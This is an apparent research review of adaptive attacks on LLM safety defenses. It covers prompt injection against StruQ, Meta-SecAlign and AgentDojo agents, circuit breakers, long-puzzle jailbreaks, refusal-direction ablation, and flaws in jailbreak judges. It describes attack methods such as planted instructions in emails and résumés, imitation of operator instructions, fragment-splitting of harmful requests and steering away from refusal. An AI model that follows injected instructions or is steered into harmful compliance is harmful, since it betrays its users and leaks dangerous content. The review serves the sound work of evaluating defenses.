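Against circuit breakers, the trained attacker's score combined the probability of a harmful target string with the verdict of HarmBench's judge. The attacker had more access than the red teamers of 2024, who saw only text and succeeded on 51.7% of their requests. It also had many more attempts, at least 160 per request across 32 sessions of five attempts each.

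Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for any that only exploited the scoring, so the 100% success rate is unlikely to be mostly judging errors. But HarmBench's judge accepts incomplete answers, and the study does not report whether the answers broke down partway through, as they often did in earlier attacks on circuit breakers. The result shows that the defense can fail on every request in the test, but not how much useful content an attacker would get.

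The study also doesn't report the same attack's success rate on an undefended model, so the result can't show whether circuit breakers made the model harder to attack.

### Prompt injection and StruQ

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas in prompt injection the user is honest and the attacker controls some of the text that the model reads while working for the user, such as an email or a web page. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize an inbox in which one message contains an instruction to send a file to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the assistant follows that instruction.

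Refusal training helps little here because the injected task may look harmless. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a job applicant whose résumé contains a hidden instruction telling the model to output the highest rating. The paper attributes the problem to applications combining the developer's instruction and outside data in one piece of text. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately.

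StruQ imitates that solution in two steps. First, a program marks the instruction and the data with special tokens reserved for this purpose, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. Second, fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions only in the part marked as instruction. Chen, Piet and colleagues built the training set from ordinary examples of instructions, data and answers:

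- Half of the examples stay as they are.
- In a quarter, the data also contains an instruction from some other example.
- In the last quarter, a fake answer comes before the added instruction, as if the model had already finished its first task.

Examples without data remain unchanged. In the others, the correct output answers the real instruction and ignores the added one. Making these examples takes almost no computation because it doesn't involve searching for an injection that fools the model.

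Chen, Piet and colleagues tested their defense, StruQ, on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B with 208 examples, and counted an attack as successful if the model obeyed an injected instruction to print a certain word. Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. TAP, which uses a language model to write attacks, succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. GCG, an optimizer, succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. For StruQ, the contrast between near-zero and 100% therefore applies only to handwritten attacks. The developers also said that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

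Nasr and colleagues let their trained attacker write a passage to go before the data. In most of its attempts against the training-based defenses, the attacker imitated instructions from the system's operator. It also got high scores without a real success by repeating the target word many times. This made the model more likely to echo the word but did not show whether it would follow an injected instruction.

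### Meta-SecAlign

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B, by giving them pairs of answers to compare. Each of the 19,157 training examples contains an input $x$ with an injected instruction, a desirable answer $y_w$ that follows the user, and an undesirable answer $y_l$ that follows the injection. The model itself wrote both answers before training: $y_w$ in response to the input without the injection, and $y_l$ in response to the injected instruction alone. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model. The margin

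$$m_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

measures how strongly the model in training favors the desirable answer, and $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the same margin for the original model. Training minimizes the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO),

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favor $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than the original did.

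The injections are as simple as StruQ's. In 90% of the examples, the added instruction is at the beginning or end of the data, and in the rest it follows a fake answer. An earlier version of the method always put the instruction at the end. Models trained that way learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it was the user's own, and often returned nothing.

The main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar, and some of the text the tools return contains an injection. AgentDojo's fixed attack template succeeded 14.7% of the time on the original Llama-3.3-70B and 1.9% on Meta-SecAlign. In both tests, the system repeated the user's request after the outside text, which is itself a defense.

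Nasr and colleagues tested 80 AgentDojo cases with and without this repetition. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding cases in which the search failed.

| Model | Fixed template | Search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, request repeated | 25% | 100% | 17 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
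| Meta-SecAlign-70B, request repeated | 4% | 99% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The rows with repetition are the fairest comparison with the developers' 1.9%, and the defense fails there too. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta-SecAlign gives "essentially no protection" against adaptive attackers. That is right for an attacker who can make 800 queries, but the training more than doubled the typical number of queries needed. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defense, resisted the search better than Meta-SecAlign.

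In a 2026 revision of the Meta-SecAlign paper, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues cite the search attack and acknowledge that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. They report that GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter model, down from 98.1% before training.

### The other nine defenses

None of the other nine defenses retrains the main model. Three rely on prompts. Spotlighting marks part of the input with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, and RPO adds an optimized safety instruction. The team's attacks succeeded against each of them at least 95% of the time. Four defenses use a separate model to detect attacks. The search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of these (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor) with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The last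 two depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the data, and the trained attacker got past it in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about MELON and 95% of the time with a full description of it, which allowed the attacker to write injections that took effect only in the first run.

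### The competition

The competition offered $20,000 in prizes and attracted more than 500 participants. Each of its 40 challenges combined a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo, and participants wrote the text that the agent would find in a tool's output. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one on each challenge won $200.

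People beat every challenge. The team published the share of submissions that succeeded against five defenses, none of which involves retraining the model, but these figures are hard to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. The prize for short attacks encouraged people to resubmit trimmed versions of an attack that already worked, so the higher share may not mean that Spotlighting made the model weaker. The published share is 0.0% for a few models, which is consistent with people beating every challenge only if successes were rare enough to round down to zero.

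### People compared with the search

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the evolutionary search on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. Each scenario combined a pair of tasks with a particular model and defense, and some used Meta-SecAlign as the model. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. People as a group also tended to need fewer queries.

This comparison favors people because a scenario counted as broken if any of up to several hundred participants broke it, while the search had only one run per scenario. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so several independent runs would probably have broken more scenarios.

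The appendix also compares the search with individual participants, only three of whom attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants also put different amounts of effort into different challenges. The evidence supports testing a defense with both people and programs, but it doesn't show that a skilled person is generally better than the search.

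*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and stronger automated attacker, a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections using about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. On scenarios from another competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red had a higher average success rate than the human participants. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, roughly matched the participants when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. The average participant is much easier to beat than the best of several hundred, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

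### How far the results reach

Choosing a different attack for each defense is reasonable for testing whether any attack works. But the team did not run all four attacks on every defense, so the results can't be used to rank the attacks. They can't be used to rank the defenses either, because the tests differed. The team followed each defense's original tests where possible, so circuit breakers faced harmful requests, StruQ had to avoid printing a word, and Meta-SecAlign had to avoid calling the wrong tool. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the rates.

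The twelve defenses also don't cover every available approach. The team left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside data. Injections would have failed against these systems in most of the chosen scenarios, because the data can't change the plan. Such systems suit a limited range of tasks, but without them the results don't show how well defenses that restrict what an agent can do hold up against attack.

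The attackers' budgets were large by the standards of earlier studies, and the paper does not report what they cost. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, rebuilt the search attack with cheaper models and estimate that 800 attempts on each of the 80 AgentDojo cases cost less than $200 in total, or less than $2.50 per case. There is no comparable estimate for the trained attacker, which needs the hardware to retrain a language model as well as many queries to the target.

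### Did the training fail because its attacks were fixed?

Nasr and colleagues compare the three training-based defenses with early work on image classifiers. Training on weak attacks, or on attacks computed in advance, did not protect classifiers against new ones. Classifiers became robust only when training generated new attacks against the current model at every step, and even then only to the kind of attack used in training.

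This explanation fits StruQ and Meta-SecAlign well, because both trained on injections that a short program could generate, without adapting them to the model. *SecAlign* (2024), which introduced the method behind Meta-SecAlign, had already suggested optimizing the injections again at every fine-tuning step. The explanation fits circuit breakers less well, because they trained on harmful answers instead of attack prompts, and this training probably missed some of the internal states that lead to such answers.

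The alternative is to search for new attacks at every training step. The study did not test this on language models, and two earlier attempts, R2D2 and latent adversarial training, had mixed results. R2D2 resisted GCG suffixes but not a prompt with a different structure, and human red teamers broke the model trained with latent adversarial training on most requests. Both results fit the warning that this kind of training protects mainly against the attacks it searches for, and they give little reason to expect it to be enough.

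In October 2026, Chen, Peng and colleagues provided a more direct test for prompt injection. During training, a language model rewrote each injection up to 240 times against the current version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model then learned from the strongest one. The researchers also changed the loss. DPO keeps a model close to the original model's behavior on the same input, but when that input contains an injection, the original tends to obey it. Their new loss, SecPO, compares the model with the original's behavior on the input without the injection:

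$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{injected}}) \;\longrightarrow\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

They then ran their version of the evolutionary search, making up to 800 attempts on each of 1,024 examples. The training had used a different search method.

| Training | ASR on Llama-3.1-8B | ASR on Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple injections, DPO loss (Meta-SecAlign) | 89.1% | 93.7% |
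| Optimized injections, DPO loss | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| Optimized injections, SecPO loss | 12.3% | 13.3% |

The results for Llama support the explanation, since stronger injections alone cut the ASR by two thirds. The results for Qwen complicate it, because Qwen also became much more robust, especially with the new loss, even though its training set was fixed. To save computation, the researchers had trained it on injections already optimized against Llama. Training on a fixed set of attacks can therefore protect against stronger attacks if the set is good enough, and part of Meta-SecAlign's weakness probably came from its loss. The table doesn't include the new loss with simple injections, so the loss's separate effect is unclear.

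The same team repeated the AgentDojo attack with its original settings on 80 cases. The search succeeded 81.3% of the time on the undefended Qwen model, 78.8% on the Meta-SecAlign version and 8.8% (seven cases) on the SecPO version. This confirms on another model that Meta-SecAlign's training barely reduces the success of a long search. The replication is not fully independent, because Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search experiments in 2025, is also an author of *SecPO* and *StruQ*.

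A language model wrote all the attacks in these tests, as in training, and no human attackers took part. The tests also cover only prompt injection, where the system can label the text that the model should not obey. A jailbreak arrives in the user's message, which the model is supposed to follow, so the SecPO results don't show that the same training would have protected circuit breakers against jailbreaks.

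## Long harmless reasoning that weakens refusal (October 2025 to 2026)

In October 2025, Zhao and colleagues published Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, which takes the same approach to every reasoning model, while that month's trained attackers had to find a separate weakness in each defense. The attack has the model work through a long, harmless puzzle before it reaches the harmful request. Against four commercial models, it succeeded on 94% to 100% of 100 HarmBench requests.

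Zhao and colleagues call their explanation refusal dilution. They argue that as a model writes more harmless reasoning, it pays less attention to the harmful words in the prompt, and the internal signal that leads to a refusal becomes too weak to trigger one. This seems to contradict the finding by Zaremba and colleagues that extra reasoning made OpenAI's models harder to attack on several tasks. It also challenges the idea behind deliberative alignment. Experiments on open models support parts of the explanation, but they don't fully connect the weaker signal to the attack's success.

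### From reasoning length to an attack

The idea came from a pilot on s1-32B, an open model whose reasoning is easy to shorten or extend. The attack success rate was 27% when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a short statement that it was finished, 51% when the model reasoned for as long as it normally would, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to think at length.

In this pilot the model reasoned about the harmful request itself, so it didn't test dilution by harmless text. Longer reasoning may have raised the success rate by giving the model more room to work out an answer. Encouraging the model to think at length also changed the prompt, and that change alone could have made the model more compliant.

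In the full attack, a second language model writes prompts that combine a puzzle with the harmful request. The attacker sends each prompt to the target, records whether the target refused and how long it reasoned, and uses both to improve the next prompt. The attack doesn't require access to the target's weights or internal states.

### Results on commercial models

Zhao and colleagues compared their attack with the forged-reasoning attack H-CoT and two others, Mousetrap and AutoRAN. Mousetrap disguises a request with a series of transformations that the model must undo. AutoRAN uses the reasoning of a model with little safety training to guide attacks on a better protected one. The table gives the ASR in percent.

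| Model | Mousetrap | AutoRAN | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44 | 69 | 99 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 47 | 94 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 60 | 61 | 100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22 | 5 | 94 |

H-CoT succeeded on 11% to 66% of the same requests. The gap is widest on Claude 4 Sonnet, where the other three attacks each succeeded at most 22% of the time.

The comparison shows that the attack works, but not that long reasoning is the cause. In one GPT-5 example from the paper, the attack also rewords the request to fit the puzzle's fictional setting, so the model never sees it in plain words. Much of the model's answer is ordinary workplace procedure. Rewording can therefore hide a request from the model and make the answer less useful to an attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers in the main test, including its own, and some of the successes may be milder than the rates suggest.

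The team also attacked GPT-5 mini on 50 requests at three settings of reasoning effort. The attack succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. The rate didn't rise steadily with effort, which it should have if longer reasoning always weakened refusal. But the largest difference is only four requests, so chance could explain the whole pattern, and the test doesn't show that more effort strengthens refusal either. Zhao and colleagues also note that the effort setting may not directly control how long the model reasons.

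### The refusal direction

To study the mechanism, the researchers turned to open models, whose internal states they could measure and change. They used the refusal direction, which Xie and colleagues had deleted from models with circuit breakers. To find it, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and averages the activations at one layer and token position. If $\mu$ is the average for harmful requests and $\nu$ the average for harmless ones, the direction and its version of length one are

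$$r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\|r\|}.$$

The refusal component of an activation $h$ is its projection onto this direction:

$$R = \langle h, \hat{r} \rangle.$$

A large $R$ means the activation resembles those for harmful requests. The researcher can remove the direction by replacing $h$ with $h - R\hat{r}$, or strengthen it by adding a multiple of $r$. Suppose $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$. Then $R = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and removing the direction leaves $(2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose refusal component is zero. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so removing one direction leaves nearly everything else unchanged.

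Zhao and colleagues did this on Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer reasoning model, using a direction taken from layer 25. Removing the direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. Because the researchers changed the direction themselves, these results are causal evidence that it can switch refusal on and off in this model. They don't show whether the puzzle attack works by weakening the same signal.

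### Evidence for dilution

A model computes each new token from earlier ones, and its attention weights determine how much each earlier token counts. If all tokens counted equally, 50 harmful tokens would receive 5% of the attention in a 1,000-token text but only about 0.1% in a 47,000-token text. Actual attention weights are far from equal, so the researchers had to measure the effect of length.

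They first tested how reasoning length affects the refusal component. They had Qwen3-14B solve a puzzle combined with a request, which produced about 47,000 tokens of puzzle reasoning. They then cut tokens from the middle to make five shorter versions, the shortest with about 1,000 tokens, and measured $R$ at the end of each. For harmful requests, longer reasoning gave a smaller refusal component in the later layers. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same trend less clearly, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

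The researchers set the length of the puzzle reasoning themselves, so this is causal evidence that more of it weakens the signal, although the model would not normally write text with its middle cut out. But they measured the signal at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model considers the request. The signal might recover once the model does so, and the experiment did not record whether the model went on to refuse.

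The attention measurement compares two parts of the prompt. If $a_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$, $H$ the harmful tokens and $P$ the puzzle tokens, the attention ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in H} a_t}{\sum_{t \in P} a_t}.$$

Both sets of tokens are in the prompt, so adding reasoning doesn't automatically lower the ratio. The ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, a drop of about a sixth. Limited memory prevented tests on longer reasoning. The refusal component and attention to the harmful words both fell as the reasoning grew, but this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

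To test for a causal link, Zhao and colleagues disabled 60 attention heads, the units that a model divides its attention among. They chose heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell as the reasoning got longer. Disabling them largely removed the difference in refusal component between harmful and harmless requests, while disabling random heads had much less effect. Of the 60 heads, those in layers 15 to 23 mattered most.

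This shows that the chosen heads help produce the refusal signal. The paper says that disabling them sharply reduces refusals, but its graphs plot the refusal component, not the share of requests refused. The result also doesn't show that a successful attack works through these heads. A more direct test would restore the signal during an attack and check whether the model starts refusing again.

*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the dilution explanation, based on 100 jailbreak attempts on Qwen3-8B, of which 42 succeeded. While writing its answer in the successful attempts, the model attended less to harmful words in the prompt than it did in the failed ones, as dilution predicts, but more to harmful words in its own reasoning. In one pair of examples, harmful words received 4.3%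 of the attention to the prompt in the failed attempt and 2.7% in the successful one, while their share of the attention to the reasoning was 0.7% in the failed attempt and 6.8% in the successful one.

The model probably has to attend to the harmful subject to write about it, so the higher attention may result from compliance rather than cause it. Either way, a successful attack doesn't make the model stop attending to the harmful subject entirely. Lin and colleagues used various common jailbreaks, so their results don't show whether long puzzles produce the same pattern.

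Outside researchers cannot make these measurements on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini or Claude 4 Sonnet, because the models' internal states are not public. Refusal dilution in these four models is therefore only inferred from experiments on Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. Dilution could explain the high attack success rates on the four models, but a simpler explanation is also possible, that the puzzle disguises the request.

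### When a reasoning model decides to refuse

A reasoning model could decide whether to refuse at any point in its chain of thought. Dilution is most plausible if the model decides late, because thousands of tokens of puzzle reasoning can then affect the decision.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models on 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and others borderline. Five chains of thought were generated for each prompt, and five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain of thought agreed with one another much more than answers to the same prompt overall. The reasoning text therefore affects whether the model refuses.

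To find out when in the reasoning a model's compliance is determined, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts for which compliance varied between chains of thought. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. Two openings with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the outcome was determined more gradually.

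They also removed the refusal direction from all four models. This increased harmful compliance, but less reliably than in chat models, and typically lowered reasoning benchmark scores by 5% to 30%. The clean result on Qwen3-14B may therefore not be typical of reasoning models.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the refusal direction from the effect of the written reasoning. They took 100 harmful requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused and steered the model's activations away from refusal under different conditions.

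| Activations steered? | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written again under steering | 94% |
| No | Reused from the steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning protected the model, since steering worked much better without it. That protection disappeared once the model could write new reasoning under steering. Even without steering, the reused reasoning made the model comply with about half of the requests, so the text alone can cause compliance.

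These results may also explain why removing a single direction seemed enough to make Qwen3-14B comply. If the model generated its reasoning with the direction removed, its 91% compliance corresponds to the 94% in the table and includes the effect of the changed reasoning. However, Yang and colleagues studied only one model and did not test which sentences in the reasoning mattered.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that the decision to refuse or comply usually comes early. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of four open models at the first token of the reasoning. It predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The same information was hard to detect through most of the prompt and became much clearer near its end.

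They then cut the reasoning off at different points and sampled eight final answers from each. They measured disagreement among the answers as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals. The measure is 1 when refusals and compliant answers are equally common, and 0 when all eight agree. After a fifth of the reasoning, it already averaged below 0.2 for every model. A constant refusal rate of 5% or 95% would give 0.19.

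Much of what looks like deliberation in the text also had no detectable effect. Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of these switches did not significantly change the outcome. The rest usually moved the outcome in the direction the text implied, so real deliberation occurs but is rare.

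The studies by Yamaguchi and colleagues and Ri and colleagues conflict less than they first appear to. The first fifth of the reasoning is still part of the reasoning, and the classifier is wrong in at least an eighth of cases, so some decisions could still change later. GPT-OSS-20B's gradual decisions also come from prompts selected because their outcomes varied.

Early decisions are a problem for the refusal dilution explanation. If a puzzle prompt already looks safe to the model when reasoning begins, the disguise mostly explains the attack's success and the long reasoning adds little. Dilution could matter a great deal if the model postpones the decision until it has finished the puzzle. Running the classifier on puzzle prompts, both at the start of the reasoning and when the model reaches the request, would help distinguish these possibilities.

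### Whether more reasoning improves refusal

Ri and colleagues also compared each model's answers with and without reasoning on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. For at least 70% of prompts, reasoning did not change whether the model usually refused. Where it did, no model improved on both kinds of prompt. Three models became more willing to answer both harmless and harmful prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

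*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same size. The reasoning models refused more jailbreak prompts but also more harmless ones. A lower attack success rate may therefore come partly from general caution, as with circuit breakers.

The strongest evidence that reasoning helps comes from requests whose purpose is hard to see. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, split 100 harmful requests into incomplete fragments and scattered them through text from books, so the model had to put them together to discover what it was helping with. With the fragments spread over 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B gave fully harmful answers 88% of the time at low reasoning effort, 60% at medium effort and 37% at high effort.

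The reasoning of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B suggests why. With 16,000 tokens of text, the model failed to recognize the harmful purpose in 72.7% of cases at low reasoning effort and 13.0% at high effort. Fu and colleagues note that this analysis is observational, so other effects of the extra reasoning may also have contributed.

The result probably differs from that of the puzzle attack because reasoning about scattered fragments can reveal the harmful purpose, while a puzzle gives the model something else to think about. *RAPO* (2026) measured how much of a model's reasoning concerned safety when it faced disguised requests. On one benchmark, the share was 27.9% when the model refused and 15.7% when the attack succeeded. The share also fell as attacks became more complex. This is again a correlation, since a model that is about to refuse will write more about safety.

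A model may also answer a harmful request even though it can recognize the harm. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, showed R1-Distill-Llama-8B requests it had already answered harmfully, together with its own reasoning, and asked it to check for risks. It identified them in 45% to 88% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The instruction to look for risks may have prompted the model to find them, but the result suggests that long reasoning doesn't erase its ability to recognize harm.

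Miao and colleagues then trained models to make such a check between the reasoning and the answer. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks from 42.8% to 23.2%, while refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell from 3.2% to 2.0%. The puzzle attack would be a useful test of this check, which would come after the puzzle, where dilution should be greatest.

Refusal rates also don't measure how much harm each successful attack can do. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, argue that reasoning makes a jailbreak less likely to succeed but makes a successful one more detailed. If reasoning cut the success rate from 40% to 20% but made each harmful answer three times as damaging, the expected harm would rise by half. Their mathematical argument assumes that reconsidering a request brings the model's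 judgment closer to people's, which a puzzle attack may prevent. In their experiments, a conversation that gradually added detail to a story got the reasoning models o1, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ to answer nearly all requests.

### Which newer models researchers have tested

The closed models in the puzzle attack's published results all date from 2025, and GPT-5 mini is the newest with a measured success rate. Fu and colleagues tested several later models, but used scattered fragments instead of puzzles. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a fully harmful answer. For split requests, the percentage is an average across three ways of dividing them.

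| Model | Whole request in 64,000 tokens of text | Split request, no added text | Split request in 64,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 28 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 15 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 73 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 65 | 85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 19 | 48 |

Apart from Gemini 3 Flash, these models almost never answered a plainly stated harmful request, even when it was buried in a long text. A large amount of harmless input is therefore not enough to break most of them. The test doesn't rule out dilution during reasoning, because the models only had to read the added text, not work through it. GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models were still vulnerable to requests whose harmful purpose they had to infer.

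## Judges that miscount successful attacks (2024 to March 2026)

Almost every attack success rate for jailbreaks depends on a judge, usually another language model. The rate will be too low if the judge misses harmful answers, and too high if it counts refusals, nonsense or useless text as harmful.

Researchers have measured how often judges flag harmless answers much more thoroughly than how often they miss harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit published in March 2026, compared four common judges with more than 6,000 human labels and found that they did little better than guessing. The audit covered only answers that another judge had already flagged, so it provides little evidence about missed harm, the error that matters most when a defense's reported attack success rate is near zero.

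### Judging by the absence of a refusal

The simplest judge searches an answer for refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with two others on eight attacks, three open models and 50 AdvBench requests. The other two judges were a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers and the language model Qwen3-30B, which followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. The table gives the average ASR over the three models, in percent.

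| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepInception (fiction) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| All eight attacks | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under two of the judges and last under the third. The team read the final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, without using a refusal phrase or giving any help.

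Keyword matching can also miss successes. On Vicuna, it counted persuasive rewording as successful on 46 requests, while Qwen3 counted all 50. On at least four requests, every answer contained a listed phrase, but Qwen3 still rated one harmful. This can happen when an answer opens with an apology and then complies. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual answers, so their figures show that the judges disagree but usually not which one is right.

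They also sent each request to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times without any attack. The ASR rose from 0% with a single try to 100% by keyword matching and 50% by Qwen3. Some of the flagged answers may be real failures of the model's training. But a judge that scored all 100 answers to each request and wrongly flagged just 0.7% of them would also produce an ASR of about 50%.

### The StrongREJECT judge

An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they got mostly empty or incoherent answers. They concluded that many judges measured only whether a model had refused, and built a judge that also considers whether the answer would help the attacker.

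Their judge is a language model that gives three ratings: whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), how specific it is ($s$) and how convincing it is ($c$). It rates $s$ and $c$ from 1 to 5, and the method rescales both to run from 0 to 1. The score is

$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}.$$

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets $(0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625$. A refusal gets 0, as does a non-refusal with the lowest rating on both scales.

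To validate the judge, Souly and colleagues collected answers to 60 requests from four models under 17 jailbreaks. Five people rated each of the 1,361 answers, and the median of their ratings served as the correct score, again from 0 to 1. In the table, bias is the judge's average score minus the average human score, and error is the average distance between the two scores on an answer.

| Judge | Bias | Error, all answers | Error, answers people rated above 0 |
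|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 |
| HarmBench's judge | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

Keyword matching was the worst of the nine judges tested. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it tended to rank less harmful jailbreaks above more harmful ones.

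OpenAI's moderation service, which flags unsafe text, made the opposite mistake. It missed most of the harm in the answers that people rated as harmful, although its overall error was lower than GPT-4's. The published averages imply that people rated about three quarters of all the answers completely harmless, so a judge that rarely flags anything can look accurate overall. A developer who relied on such a judge would overestimate how well a defense works.

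### Answers that comply but don't help

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks also make models less capable, which would explain why judges that look only for refusals overcount successful attacks so much. To separate ability from willingness, they first applied 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to Dolphin, a model without refusal training. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so if a jailbreak lowers its scores, its answers must have become worse. They then gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions with the same jailbreaks applied.

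In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most. The exam result is more convincing because the questions have known answers and need no judge. A few attacks, including PAIR and persuasive rewording, still scored well. An attacker who could pick the best of the 37 jailbreaks for every request would average a StrongREJECT score of 0.95 on GPT-4o. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because taking the highest of 37 scores favors answers that the judge overrated.

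In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken, without using a judge. They trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as biology and mathematics, then jailbroke them and checked their answers against the known correct ones. Eight jailbreaks consistently lowered accuracy across five sets of questions. In mathematics, every jailbreak got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. The loss may differ for harmful requests, since these models were trained to refuse harmless ones.

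Whether a wrong answer should count as a successful attack depends on what is being measured. If a model trained to refuse makes a serious attempt to help, the training has failed even if the instructions would not work, and HarmBench's judge counts such attempts as successes. HarmBench's success rates are therefore too high for estimating the danger to the public, which depends on whether the instructions work.

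### Answers that are wrong on purpose

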